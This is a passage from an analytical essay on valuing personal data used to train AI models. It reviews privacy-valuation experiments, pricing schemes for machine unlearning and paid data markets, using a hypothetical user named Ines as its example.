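Ines can find out most about her chat, because the company has a policy on training and she has a setting to control it. But the policies are vague. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of the leading developers' privacy policies, notes that they use words such as "may" and concludes that a company is training on chats unless it explicitly rules this out. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations.

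Her forum post is harder to trace. OpenAI lists public forums among its sources but not individual posts, and testing the chatbot wouldn't show for certain whether it was trained on hers. She could only guess that any model trained on the open web since 2019 might have learned from it.

Even the company has difficulty predicting what someone could infer from a person's data. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give the example of the American retailer Target, which used purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products to work out that customers were pregnant. One father learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after Target sent her advertisements for baby products. Customers buying cotton balls are unlikely to have thought of them as health data. Similarly, Ines can't foresee everything that a model might help someone conclude from her post.

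Nobody can tell Ines what harm may come later, because it depends on who gets access to the model, how good extraction attacks become and whether her next employer thinks to ask the model about her. In February 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But a general worry doesn't give Ines a probability she could use to set a price.

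A person could look up some companies' revenue, but the estimate of how much of it comes from their data depends on the valuation method, as the previous section showed. California requires a business to estimate what people's data is worth only if it offers to pay for the data.

### The same two dollars

People don't put a consistent price on their data, even when they know exactly what they are giving up. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) showed this at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Over three weekend days, research assistants offered women entering two clothes shops a gift card for filling in a short survey. The survey was a decoy for an experiment about the cards. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link its purchases to the shopper's name.

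Some shoppers received one of the cards and could swap it for the other. The rest chose between the two, and the researchers varied which card they described first.

| How the shopper got the choice | Share ending up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Already held the anonymous card | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, identified card described first | 26.7% |
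| Already held the identified $12 card | 9.7% |

Let u(w, p) be how much a shopper values having wealth w and privacy p. In standard economic theory, she should choose the $10 anonymous card over the $12 tracked card if u(w + 10, private) is greater than u(w + 12, tracked). This comparison doesn't depend on which card she already has, so the four percentages should have been about the same. But shoppers who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with it as those who started with the tracked card. Confusion doesn't explain the result, because when another group chose between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 tracked card, 95.7% took the better one.

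The order in which the researchers described the cards had only a marginally significant effect. All the participants were also female and the stakes were small, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the starting point had a large effect, and the researchers assigned the cards at random. The review *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes to Acquisti and colleagues a rough estimate that people demand about 5.5 times as much to give up privacy as they would pay to get it. The ratio for ordinary consumer goods is about half that.

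Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, found an even larger gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 a month to let others have access to it. People also demanded significantly more when the researchers mentioned health data than when they mentioned demographic data such as age. People may exaggerate in surveys because they don't have to go through with the deal. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007), in *When 25 Cents is too much*, had already found that people ask far more to sell their information than they would spend to protect it.

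A company that wanted to pay Ines as little as possible could ask what she would pay to have her post removed from the model. She would probably name a much higher figure if asked what she would accept to give up her right to deletion. Which question is right depends on who holds the entitlement, and the experiments can't determine that. If Article 17 gives Ines a right to erasure, she is like the shopper who already holds the anonymous card, and the company should ask what she would accept.

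### Pizza and private messages

People also give up data for very small rewards. In autumn 2014, a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) studied the 3,108 who signed up. The form asked students for their friends' email addresses. Half of them were asked a second time and offered a pizza to share with those friends. The share of these students who gave only invalid addresses fell from 5% without the pizza to 2.5% with it. Students who had said they cared a lot about privacy responded to the pizza much as everyone else did.

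This experiment does not prove that people place little value on privacy, though it is often cited as proof. About 95% of the students gave at least one real address without any reward, so the pizza changed the behaviour of only a few. The pizza also gave them an ordinary reason to name their friends. The addresses belonged to those friends, who had no say in whether they were shared.

In the same experiment, the researchers showed half the students a text about encryption software that had no bearing on how private their Bitcoin transactions would be. They expected the text to make students more careful, but these students did less to avoid surveillance, possibly because it made them feel protected. This result is more troubling for anyone who relies on consent, because a company could have the same effect on Ines by truthfully telling her that it encrypts its servers.

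In *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022) offered 4,149 American Facebook users money for everything in their accounts, including photographs and private messages. Each person named the lowest amount they would accept, and a computer then drew a random offer. If the offer was higher than that amount, they were paid the offer for uploading their data.

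This procedure gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose the least Ines would accept is $300. If she says $1,000 and the computer draws $600, she misses a deal she would have accepted. If she says $100 and it draws $150, she has to choose between selling her data for less than her minimum and backing out. The deals were real, and 14 of the 18 people selected to upload their data did so.

The median price was $750, but few people asked for an amount near it. A large group asked for less than $250, and about a quarter asked for $10,000 or more. Many chose round numbers, which suggests they were guessing. The median was $1,000 for men and $558 for women, and $1,000 for white users and $500 for Black users. These gaps remained after the researchers accounted for income, education, Facebook use and views on privacy.

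They then told half the participants that Facebook expected to earn about $400 per North American user over the next three years. They told the other half that users in a settlement with Facebook had received $400 each. (This was the Illinois face recognition case, whose guaranteed minimum was somewhat lower.) Everyone could then change their price. Of those who had asked for less than $400, 53% changed it, nearly always upwards, while people who had asked for more hardly changed theirs. In a separate test with 251 people who got no new information, only six changed their price.

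### What people say about AI training

Most of these studies predate chatbots. The best recent evidence on AI training comes from Zou's survey, which showed each user six pairs of imaginary subscription plans. The plans differed in price, whether the company trained on conversations, whether humans reviewed them, and whether answers contained advertising. Dividing a feature's effect on people's choices by the effect of a one-dollar change in price gives the feature's value in dollars.

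In Zou's study, users would pay $2.97 a month to keep their conversations out of training and $11.20 to keep human reviewers from reading them. For highly sensitive tasks, the amounts rose to $4.35 and $15.24. The $2.97 is fairly close to Winegar and Sunstein's $5, which also measures what people would pay. Zou didn't ask how much users would want in return for allowing training, which would probably be a good deal more. The plans were also hypothetical and covered only future chats, so they don't show how much people would want for a forum post that a company had already used.

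In two American experiments with 2,500 people in all, more than 64% asked for only 25 cents to $2 for their data from the social network X (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025). Neither the type of buyer nor a promised privacy safeguard made a significant difference. In France, by contrast, the most common price range in CNIL's *Monetisation of personal data* was €10 to €30 a month, which 28% of people chose, while 35% wouldn't sell their data at any price.

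| Study | What people put a price on | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winegar and Sunstein | Access to their personal data | Would pay to prevent it | $5 a month |
| Winegar and Sunstein | Access to their personal data | Would accept to allow it | $80 a month |
| Collis and colleagues | Everything in a Facebook account | Would accept, once | $750 |
| Alizadeh and Gilardi | Data from X | Would accept | $0.25 to $2 |
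| CNIL | Their personal data | Would accept | €10 to €30 a month, or no sale |
| Zou | Training on future chats | Would pay to prevent it | $2.97 a month |

The amounts aren't strictly comparable, because the data and the terms differ. Collis and colleagues calculate that their $750 is only about $6 for each month the median person had been on Facebook. Still, the amounts vary far too widely for a court to pick one as the value of Ines's data.

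### Why the answers disagree

Ignorance explains part of the spread, since many people changed their price after learning what their data was worth to Facebook. But prices still varied widely after everyone had the information. Participants who believed privacy was a fundamental right initially asked for more and were less likely to change their price. Collis and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 652 members of the Data Dividend Project, Andrew Yang's campaign for payments to users, who presumably knew more about the subject. Their median price was higher, at $1,000, but 29.4% of them changed their price after seeing the information, about the same share as in the main group.

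The endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they have it, is the best explanation of the gift card results. Economic theory allows a small gap between what people will pay and what they will accept, because someone asked to pay has less money to spend, but this can't explain a fivefold difference over $2. The endowment effect doesn't explain why two people give such different amounts in answer to the same question. The most likely cause is real differences in preference.

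Economists divide preferences for privacy into two kinds. An instrumental preference is a fear of consequences, such as losing a job. An intrinsic one is a dislike of being known, even when nothing bad follows. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* estimates the intrinsic part at between $0 and $5 for each demographic detail, depending on the person. Ines's fear that the hospital will find out is instrumental, and her objection to the company using her words is closer to intrinsic. Better information about risk could change her fear, but it has little bearing on her objection.

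Athey and colleagues acknowledge that their results could support two opposite policies. Perhaps small rewards and reassuring texts lead people away from what they really want, in which case the law should protect them. Or perhaps people's behaviour shows what they really want, and their survey answers don't. The experiment doesn't settle which is right, but the second view is hard to square with the gift card results. If behaviour reveals true preferences, the shoppers' true preferences depended on which card they had just been given. Svirsky's *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (2018) also uses an experiment to show that neither true preferences nor ignorance fully explains such behaviour.

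Nielsen (2024) found that many Americans treat selling personal data as taboo and refuse to name a price for it, though they will name one for paper. In CNIL's survey, 60% of the people who wouldn't pay for better privacy wouldn't sell their data either. Both refusals make sense for someone who believes that privacy is already theirs and that not everything has a price. The psychologist Shane Frederick suggested to Acquisti and colleagues that sellers may name high prices to signal that their dignity isn't for sale. If so, someone who asks for $10,000 is refusing to sell.

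People do much better when the question is clear. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), an experiment with 610 people, participants decided whether to use AI personalisation that carried a risk of leaking their data, and could bid for a label that guaranteed no leak. The average bid was close to what theory predicts for someone weighing up the losses, though some people overpaid. Participants knew what a leak would cost them and what the label would do. Nobody can tell Ines either of these things about her post, so if she gives a strange answer, it might be because the question is unclear.

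All four explanations probably contribute. The endowment effect has the strongest evidence, because researchers can assign starting points at random. For AI training, though, the poorly posed question may matter more, because the facts needed to answer it are missing.

### What a price proves

If Ines takes the $20, her acceptance is weak evidence that the amount was fair, though the company will want to treat it as proof. She didn't know what she was selling, and someone with less money or confidence might have settled for even less. Refusing also wouldn't remove her post's influence from the model, whereas a shopper who turned down the $12 card kept her privacy. Anyone would take $20 over nothing, so her acceptance shows only that she wasn't offended enough to refuse the money.

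A high price is equally weak evidence of loss. Someone who asks for $10,000 hasn't necessarily suffered $10,000 of harm, and a court would be right not to award it on that basis. But her answer shows that she objects, and paying her more wouldn't resolve the objection.

The uncertainty could change what a company ought to do. In the invented case above, the 10 million people's reservation prices added up to $154 million, so paying them would cost less than retraining the model for $200 million. But suppose the company had estimated those prices by asking what people would pay to have their data removed. If people would really demand 5.5 times as much to let it stay, the total would be about $850 million, and retraining would be much cheaper.

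Winegar and Sunstein conclude that policymakers should give little or no weight to either measure unless someone has first corrected the missing information and the biases. They are right about the amounts, but perhaps too pessimistic about how people rank different kinds of data. People asked for more when health data was involved, and in Zou's survey they would pay more to protect sensitive tasks than trivial ones. Even if an individual price is nearly meaningless, people probably do mind more about their medical history than about their age.

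### Would more information help?

The evidence is mixed on whether telling people how companies use their data leads them to protect it. Zou found that users who knew whether their assistant trained on chats had adopted an average of 0.34 more protective tools, out of five, than those who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more tools. The link with knowledge is only a correlation, and people who want to protect themselves may be the ones who look up the policy. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the newer version of the MIT experiment, reports that more information about the trade-offs didn't stop students from acting against their own stated preferences.

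Telling people that their data was used would still be worthwhile. Ines can't object to training she doesn't know about, and a notice naming the models trained on her chat would cost the company little. Notifying her about her forum post would be harder, because the company would first have to identify her. A notice also couldn't cover everything. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that people can consent to the use of their data for training, but not meaningfully to all the outputs that might result, since nobody can foresee them. A promise about results, like the label in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, would be more useful than a description of the process, but a company can't honestly guarantee that a large language model will never reveal Ines's epilepsy.

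There is better evidence for disclosing revenue. In the Facebook experiment, disclosure raised the lowest prices people asked for. Women, Black users and people on low incomes were overrepresented among those asking for little, so it narrowed the gaps between groups but did not close them. Some of this may be anchoring, where people are drawn towards a number they have just seen, since the share asking for exactly $400 rose from 0.9% to 7.3%. But anchoring alone should also have lowered the high prices, and they did not fall.

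Much would depend on who chose the number. The invented company makes $50 a year in profit per person, but the methods described earlier put one person's share at $5 or at less than a tenth of a cent. A company could defend any of these as an honest estimate, and it would presumably publish the smallest.

People also can't judge their own risk from revenue figures. Wu (2025), in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, found that people are more reluctant to share data when it is clear that the recipient can make money by passing it on, and that worries about more parties seeing the data don't explain this. They seem to mind the profit itself. Telling Ines what the company earns might therefore make her angrier, with good reason, without helping her estimate the chance that her employer finds out.

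The third remedy is to have experts set a schedule of payments instead of asking individuals for a price. Workers' compensation systems in many American states do this for injuries, with a fixed award for the loss of a particular finger. A schedule for AI training could pay more for health data than for holiday photographs, and more still if tests showed that the model had memorised the record. It would use people's rankings of different kinds of data, which are reliable, but not the amounts they name. It would also pay Ines the same as a more confident person with the same kind of data.

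Nobody seems to have tried a schedule of fixed payments for AI training, so the evidence is indirect. Illinois's fixed sums for face and fingerprint data show that such amounts are easy to apply, but that a legislature can set them so high that nobody expects a company to pay in full. Naggita and LaChance also suggested setting prices in advance. Experts don't know what will happen to Ines in ten years either, but they can study thousands of people at once, and a 1% chance of serious harm that no one person could see would show up clearly in a group that size.

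A schedule would underpay people who care unusually strongly about their data, including the third of CNIL's respondents who wouldn't sell at any price. It should therefore set what a company owes for influence it can't remove, but not give the company permission to use more data. The amounts would also need regular revision. If someone found an easy way to extract individual forum posts from old models, a figure that experts had set when this was nearly impossible would be far too low.

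## How can a company set a price without knowing each person's preferences?

A company could make people an offer instead of following a fixed schedule, so that someone who minds a lot can refuse. In simulations of this approach, a company that knows nothing about anyone's preferences does about as well as one that knows everything. But unlike Ines, the simulated people can always have their data removed if they dislike the offer.

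### Charging people to delete their data

In one of the earliest pricing schemes for machine unlearning, people pay the company to remove their data. In *The Price of Forgetting*, Cui and Cheung (2024) argue that laws like the GDPR are unfair to companies, which have to pay for unlearning and end up with a worse model. In their scheme, the company announces a price for each record it removes, and each person decides how many to have removed.

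The company's cost of removing s records in total is

C(s) = αA(s) + βT(s),

where A is the accuracy the model loses, T is the computing time, and α and β convert both into the same units. Cui and Cheung chose the formulas for A and T after running experiments on three small public datasets: handwritten digits, photographs of objects, and American census records. They trained a small model on each, deleted between none and all of the data in steps of 10%, and retrained, either from scratch or with SISA, the sharding method described earlier. No retraining took more than a few minutes. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster and faster, so they used an exponential curve, A(s) = A₁e^(A₂s) − A₃. If D is the total number of records, the time is T₀(D − s) when anyone deletes anything and zero when nobody does. Removing a single record therefore costs the most time, because the company has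 to retrain on everything that's left.

They assume that a person who removes x records gains λ ln(x + 1) in privacy, where λ measures how much the person cares. The logarithm means that each further deletion is worth less than the one before. The person removes records until the next one is worth no more than its price, which gives

x = λ/b − 1.

Suppose a person has 10 records and a λ of 15. At a price of 3 per record, the person removes 4 of them, pays 12 and gains about 24 in privacy. The person would remove all 10 at a price below about 1.4 and none at a price above 15.

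Cui and Cheung simulated 6,000 people with 10 records each and values of λ spread evenly between 0.5 and 30. Their scheme was the only one that made the company a profit. When everyone who knew about the right to erasure could use it for free, the company made large losses. Its profit under their scheme also grew with the share of people who knew about the right, because each of them is a potential customer.

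This proposal fails in Europe because the GDPR requires companies to handle erasure requests free of charge unless they are clearly unfounded or excessive. The complaint about unfairness is also weak, because the law deliberately puts the cost of deletion on the company, which chose to train on the data. But Cui and Cheung's cost formula and their rule for x are useful whether companies pay people or people pay companies, and later researchers have borrowed both.

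The 2024 scheme sets one price for everyone, so the company must make assumptions about how λ varies across the population. Cui and Cheung (2025) published a longer version in a journal, which Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, describe as giving each person their own price. The longer version also allows for people caring about the model's accuracy, because they use the model themselves, and for the privacy curve bending more sharply for some people than for others. The company therefore has to know three private facts about each person. No company could learn these reliably, and trying to would mean building profiles of people who want it to hold less information about them.

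### Paying selected people to stay

In *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the company pays only some people. The paper studies federated learning, in which each person's device trains a shared model on its own data and sends the company only the resulting parameter changes. People join voluntarily and can withdraw later.

Before training, the company publishes a menu of options, each pairing an amount of data with a reward. People who mind sharing their data less choose options that ask for more data and pay more. The company learns how much people mind from what they choose, provided that it has designed the menu so that nobody gains by picking an option meant for someone else. It has to pay extra for this, because everyone except the group that minds most expects to receive more than the least they would accept.

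After training, each person finds out how badly the shared model fits their data. A bad fit means the data is unusual, which Ding and colleagues treat as a greater privacy risk. Some people then regret joining and ask to withdraw, but they must give back the whole reward. Without that rule, people could collect the money and then have all their data deleted.

The company now decides which of these people to keep. It estimates each person's contribution with a version of the Shapley value and offers a retention payment to those worth keeping. The payment is

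cost of extra training + privacy cost − reward already paid.

When people leave, the devices of those who remain do extra training to remove the leavers' data. Suppose Marta has received a reward of 50, her privacy cost turns out to be 60, and the extra training would cost her 10. The company offers her 20 more to stay. If she stays, her rewards and costs both total 70. If she leaves, she returns the 50 and avoids both costs. She is equally well off either way, apart from the training her device has already done.

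Ding and colleagues deliberately avoided a generous payment because it would tempt people to threaten to leave to collect it. A person who complains and stays gets compensation for the loss but no share of what the company gains by keeping the data.

Ding and colleagues simulated 5,000 people, of whom about 14 asked to leave, and the company kept about half of those 14. Planning the rewards and retention payments together cut the company's costs by up to 53.91% compared with setting the rewards first and considering departures later. It saved at most 11.59% compared with letting everyone leave who wanted to. They acknowledge that the company's savings come at the expense of the people it pays.

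They also asked whether a company should allow withdrawal at all. When removal is expensive, the company prefers to forbid withdrawal, while people as a group usually earn more if it is allowed. When people fear being locked in, the company has to offer much bigger rewards to get anyone to join, so these preferences tend to reverse. Both results assume that people can refuse to join. Nobody offered Ines a menu before training on her forum post, so the company never had to pay more to overcome her fear of being locked in.

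She also wouldn't get a retention payment under this design, because her post adds nothing measurable to the model and the company would rather let her leave. That would suit her if leaving removed her post's influence on the model, but the remaining devices only continue training the existing model without her data. A simplified form of this approach failed Google's audit.

Two later designs let people choose an option between staying and leaving entirely. In *A Truthful Incentive Scheme Based on Data Forgetting Game* (2025), people can withdraw part of their data, and the company pays them to leave more of it in. *The Right to Be Forgotten Versus the Need to Be Remembered* lets each person set how thoroughly the model forgets them, and the company pays for less thorough forgetting. This second design at least puts an explicit price on incomplete removal, for which people currently receive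 no payment.

### A rising price

Han and colleagues try to set a price without any knowledge of individuals. In their example, a mobile phone operator has trained a language model on customers' location logs and session records to help run its network. Customers can demand deletion, but the operator would rather pay them to leave their data in the model.

The operator announces a low price per record. Each customer privately decides how many records to leave in the model at that price, and the operator pays for them. It then raises the price slightly and lets customers leave in more. It stops when another record would save the operator less than the price. The operator never learns anyone's preference λ and needs only the total number of records on offer at each price.

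Han and colleagues use the same privacy curve as Cui and Cheung. A person with d records who is offered a price B for each one leaves in

y = d + 1 − λ/B,

as long as this is between zero and d. The number taken out is λ/B − 1, exactly as when people pay for deletion. In theory, then, the same price leads to the same deletions whoever holds the right, and only the direction of the payment changes.

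Suppose Rui is a customer with 6,000 records and a λ of 15. If he deletes them all, the last deletion is worth 15/6,001 to him, or about 0.0025, so he won't leave any record in for less than that. At a price of 0.005 per record, he leaves in 3,001 records and deletes 2,999. He receives about 15.0 and gives up privacy he values at 15 × ln(6,001/3,000), or about 10.4, so he gains about 4.6.

The seller does this well only if 0.005 is the first price he accepts. If he sells as the price rises in steps of 0.001, he has already sold some records for less.

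| Price per record | Records left in | Total received, selling as the price rises | Total received, waiting for this price | Privacy given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 1,001 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.004 | 2,251 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.005 | 3,001 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 10.4 |

Selling along the way leaves him only 1.4 better off instead of 4.6. If the price rose in very small steps, he would receive almost exactly the 10.4 he lost. The rising price therefore comes close to Ding and colleagues' retention payment, with people recovering their loss and the company keeping nearly all the gain. Han and colleagues noticed this in an earlier version of the work. Han, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *Quotation-Based Data Retention Mechanism for Data Privacy in LLM-Empowered Network Services* that a rising price benefits the company significantly more than a single price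 does, and customers somewhat less.

Han and colleagues prove that someone who knows how the bidding will go should sell everything at one price. Their simulated customers sell early because they don't know when the price will stop rising, and waiting too long means getting nothing. But Han and colleagues also consider a company that repeats the bidding after each model update, with customers learning from the previous stopping price. By the second or third time, many customers would presumably wait, and the company would have to pay more.

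An offer for all of Rui's data at once would have to be much larger. Giving up all 6,000 records costs him 15 × ln(6,001), or about 130.5, an average of roughly 0.022 per record. The last record alone costs him 10.4, about as much as the first 3,001 together. A uniform price per record would have to exceed 10.4 before he left all his records in, and no company would pay that much for each record in a location log.

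A company avoids retraining only if everyone leaves in all their data. Han and colleagues' cost formula has the same jump as Cui and Cheung's, so a company that keeps 99% of the data still has to retrain on that 99%. They propose that, after buying as many records as it wants, the company should keep announcing higher prices without buying, in case everyone would agree to leave in everything. With their privacy curve, this would almost never succeed. Making each person one all-or-nothing offer would be far cheaper, but the company would have to guess how large to make it, and a single refusal would still force it to retrain.

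### How much does the company's ignorance cost?

Han and colleagues simulated 10 people with 6,000 records each and λ between 0.5 and 30, and repeated this 5,000 times with new random people. They measured total welfare, which is what the company saves by not unlearning plus the value of the privacy people keep. Payments don't change this total because they only move money between the company and the people.

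When the simulated people also cared about the model's accuracy, the rising price reached a welfare of 1,977, compared with 1,968 for personalised prices, which require the company to know everything about everyone.

| What the company does | Total welfare if everyone knows their rights |
|---|---|
| Rising price, people sell as it rises | 1,988 |
| Rising price, people predict each other perfectly | 1,987 |
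| Personalised prices | 1,976 |
| One price for everyone, after Cui and Cheung | 1,520 |
| Deletes everything on request, without payment | 1,329 |
| Keeps everything and compensates people in full | 1,106 |

Personalised prices should score at least as high as the other schemes, since a company that knows each person's preferences could always copy those schemes. They score slightly lower, probably because of random variation or because the program found only approximately the best prices. The total of 1,106 is also odd, because compensation only moves money, so the total should equal the amount the company gets by keeping everything for free, about 950.

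Neither oddity undermines the main result, which has a simple explanation. Welfare is highest when everyone's last deletion is worth the same amount to them and that amount equals what the deletion costs the company. A common price meets the first condition because each person deletes until the next deletion is worth exactly that price. Personal prices mostly change who gets the money. When Han and colleagues gave the company estimates of people's preferences with typical errors of 500%, personalised pricing lost only about 8% of its welfare.

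The result changes when people offer more data than the company wants to buy. Han and colleagues created this situation by making accuracy and computing time more valuable. The result was then 4,604 with the rising price, 61% of the 7,581 with personalised prices. They attribute the gap to the uniform price, which can't direct purchases towards the people who mind least. The company can ration by taking the biggest sellers first, the smallest first, a share from everyone, or people at random, but none of these rules depends on how much each person minds.

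Han and colleagues consider this case unusual because they expect retraining costs to be moderate, which may be right for a phone operator. In their main simulation, retraining costs at most about 17 units, while the loss in accuracy from deleting everything is worth about 956. The proportions are nearly reversed for a company like OpenAI, because removing Ines's post wouldn't measurably affect accuracy but retraining could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 61% may therefore be a better guide to chatbots than the paper's headline figure of 99%, although a simulation of 10 people is weak evidence about both chatbots and phone operators.

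### The cost of people's own ignorance

The simulation also varied the share of people who were informed. The company keeps uninformed people's data for free, whatever scheme it uses for the rest. Under the rising price, welfare increased steadily from about 950 when nobody was informed to about 1,988 when everyone was.

In this simulation, more than 1,000 units are lost because people don't know their rights, and almost none because the company doesn't know their preferences. A regulator with a limited budget would do far better to tell people that they can ask for deletion than to help companies guess what people would accept. In the invented case used earlier, where 1% of people had asked, even perfect pricing would do nothing for the other 99%.

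The company has little reason to tell people about their right. If nobody is informed, the total of 950 consists entirely of the company's own saving, and people's privacy adds nothing to it. In the 2025 version of the simulation, with everyone informed, the company's payoff was about 684 and people received about 1,150. In Cui and Cheung's scheme, the company profits from informed people because they pay for deletion. If the company has to pay them instead, it loses money for each person who learns about the right, so the notices should come from someone else.

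Informing people doesn't always raise total welfare, however. When people offer more data than the company wants, Han and colleagues' cost formula implies a welfare of roughly 6,370 if nobody is informed and the company keeps everything, compared with the 4,604 that the rising price achieves when everyone is informed. The total is lower when people are informed because a few deletions force the company to retrain on all the remaining data, which is expensive under the formula. This doesn't justify keeping people uninformed, since the higher total goes entirely to the company, but it does mean that the gain from informing them depends on how much retraining costs.

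### Does privacy follow a logarithm?

The logarithm makes the mathematics convenient, but there is little reason to think privacy works this way. Under the formula, Rui gains as much from deleting his first record as from deleting his last 3,001. Cui and Cheung assume that the deleted records are a random sample of a person's data. If Rui deletes one random location log out of 6,000, the other 5,999 still show where he lives. He gains almost nothing from the first deletion and a great deal from the last few, the opposite of what the formula predicts. People with such data would tend to delete all of it or none, and a price per record would suit them badly.

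The logarithm makes more sense if Rui chooses what to delete and starts with the visits to a clinic. But then the records differ, and the company's cost formula, which only counts them, becomes doubtful too. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) starts from the observation that some records contribute more to a model than others, and that ignoring this when deleting them can significantly damage the model's accuracy. Ines's case is simpler because she has only one post. The company just raises its offer until she accepts, so the shape of the curve doesn't matter.

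Han and colleagues did test other curves. They replaced the logarithm with

λ(x + 1)^(1−k) / (1 − k),

where k runs from 0, which makes every deletion worth the same, up to 1, which gives back the logarithm. The rising price kept up with personalised pricing throughout. None of these curves is flat at first and steep at the end, though, so the test left out the case that seems most realistic for location data. The choice of curve also has a huge effect on the amounts. With the same λ of 15 and k at one half, all of Rui's data would be worth about 2,294 to him, against 130.5 with the logarithm.

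### Do people know their own λ?

Under the rising price, people only decide how many records to leave in at each price, without having to state a λ. Han and colleagues present this as an advantage because it requires no strategic skill. But the decisions still have to reflect some stable preference, and the experiments in the previous section suggest that the question itself affects how people answer.

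In theory, it makes no difference to Rui whether he pays or is paid, but real people seem to demand about 5.5 times as much when selling as they would pay when buying. If Rui's λ is 15 when he has to pay, it might be about 82 when the company asks him to sell. He would then refuse to leave any records in until the price reached nearly 0.014, but in Han and colleagues' main simulation the price stopped rising at around 0.008.

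An estimate of λ from one kind of question can't safely be used for the other, which counts against any scheme that infers preferences from past behaviour. A company that uses a rising price avoids this mistake by asking people the right question directly. The method still can't help people who don't know what their records reveal. The people in these studies are all simulated, so nobody has shown that real customers would respond sensibly to a series of rising offers for fractions of a cent.

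### When nobody can leave

All of these designs assume that the company removes the data of people who turn down the money. Han and colleagues note that large language models are hard to retrain, but they still give unlearning a fixed price, which treats it as something the company can buy. No fast method reliably removes a person's data from a large model.

The price depends on what each side would have without a deal, so the bargain works only if the company would otherwise unlearn the person's data. The company pays to avoid the cost of unlearning. If it would keep the data in the model regardless, it has no such cost to avoid and would offer nothing.

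Suppose that refusing the money gives Rui only a one in ten chance of real removal. The company's expected saving falls to a tenth of what it was. The lowest price Rui would take also falls to a tenth, because he probably wouldn't have got the privacy anyway. They can still make a deal in which he leaves in 3,001 records, but at 0.0005 each he receives 1.5 instead of 15. As the chance of removal approaches zero, so does the payment. The harm that his data in the model could do him hasn't changed, so a low price under such a scheme proves as little as Ines's acceptance of the $20.

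The chance of real removal may be low even where removal is technically possible. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *Governing AI Forgetting* that AI operators "routinely fail to comply with data deletion requests", and they propose audits backed by penalties. A penalty would restore some of Rui's bargaining power, since the company would pay to avoid it, but only if the auditor could tell whether the influence of his data had been removed from the model or the model had only stopped mentioning him.

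Ines can still threaten to keep her post out of the next model, and a company could easily leave it out. But the threat gives her almost no bargaining power, because the next model would do just as well without her. A group has more power. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, used data valuation to choose which records simulated groups would ask to delete from image-recognition models, and found that well-chosen requests could significantly change how the models behaved. Han and colleagues argue that customers wouldn't band together to withhold data, because they all want an accurate model. That may be true of phone customers who depend on a good network, but Ines has never needed the chatbot to know about her seizure.

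For data already in a model that the company won't retrain, full compensation for the loss is the only one of these payments left. For Rui that is 130.5, because the company keeps everything and he can't choose to take out the sensitive half. This is also the payment for which the company most needs to know λ. It can't learn λ by raising its offer until people accept, since someone with no alternative should accept any amount, and if it asks them, they have a reason to exaggerate. A court or regulator would have to estimate the loss instead.

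The 10 people in the simulation value complete deletion at about 1,330 in total, while the company saves about 956 by keeping all their data. A company that had to compensate them for the full amount would rather delete all the data, if it could.

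## Would markets or collective schemes pay people fairly?

Researchers have tested the pricing schemes above only on simulated people, but AI companies already pay real people for personal data such as phone calls, videos of housework and years of office messages. These payments are for new data, not for what a model has already learned, so Ines's forum post earns her nothing. The prices still matter to her, because a court or company that has to value her data will probably look at what similar data sells for.

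### What people earn from their own data

In September 2025, an app called Neon was among the most downloaded on American iPhones. It recorded its users' phone calls and sold the recordings for AI training. According to Heise's *For AI training*, Neon paid 15 to 30 cents a minute ($9 to $18 an hour), up to $30 a day. Ines would have earned $1.50 to $3 for a ten-minute call telling a friend about her first seizure. Neon's terms gave it an irrevocable licence to the recordings. The app went offline within days because TechCrunch had found that users could access other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts.

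Prices for pictures are harder to find. In *Kled V3 Expands Rewards and Contributor Tools*, Patel (2026) promised that AI companies would pay more than $20 million to users of Kled, a marketplace where people upload their own files. That total doesn't show how much a single photograph earns. Reuters reported in 2024 that AI companies typically paid one data dealer $1 to $2 per image and $2 to $4 per short video, and the dealer shared the money with its suppliers. At those prices, Ines's wedding photograph would have earned her about a dollar.

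Some companies pay people to make new recordings. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes the startup Memories.ai, which has gig workers film their own physical work to train robots and whose customers include three leading AI companies. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on people who film themselves doing household chores. These people know what they are selling and can stop whenever they like. Their pay is closer to a wage than to payment for giving up privacy.

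The contracts can require sellers to take on a lot of risk for little money. Under Claru's *Content Submission, Likeness Release, and Indemnity Terms*, people who upload material certify that they have consent from every identifiable person in it. The consent must cover AI training, licensing and "other lawful purposes" by Claru, its customers and anyone they license the material to. To sell the wedding photograph for a dollar on these terms, Ines would need permission from every recognisable guest. She would also promise to maintain those permissions, so she might break the contract if a cousin changed her mind a year later. The terms also include an indemnity, which usually means the seller covers the buyer's losses if somebody sues.

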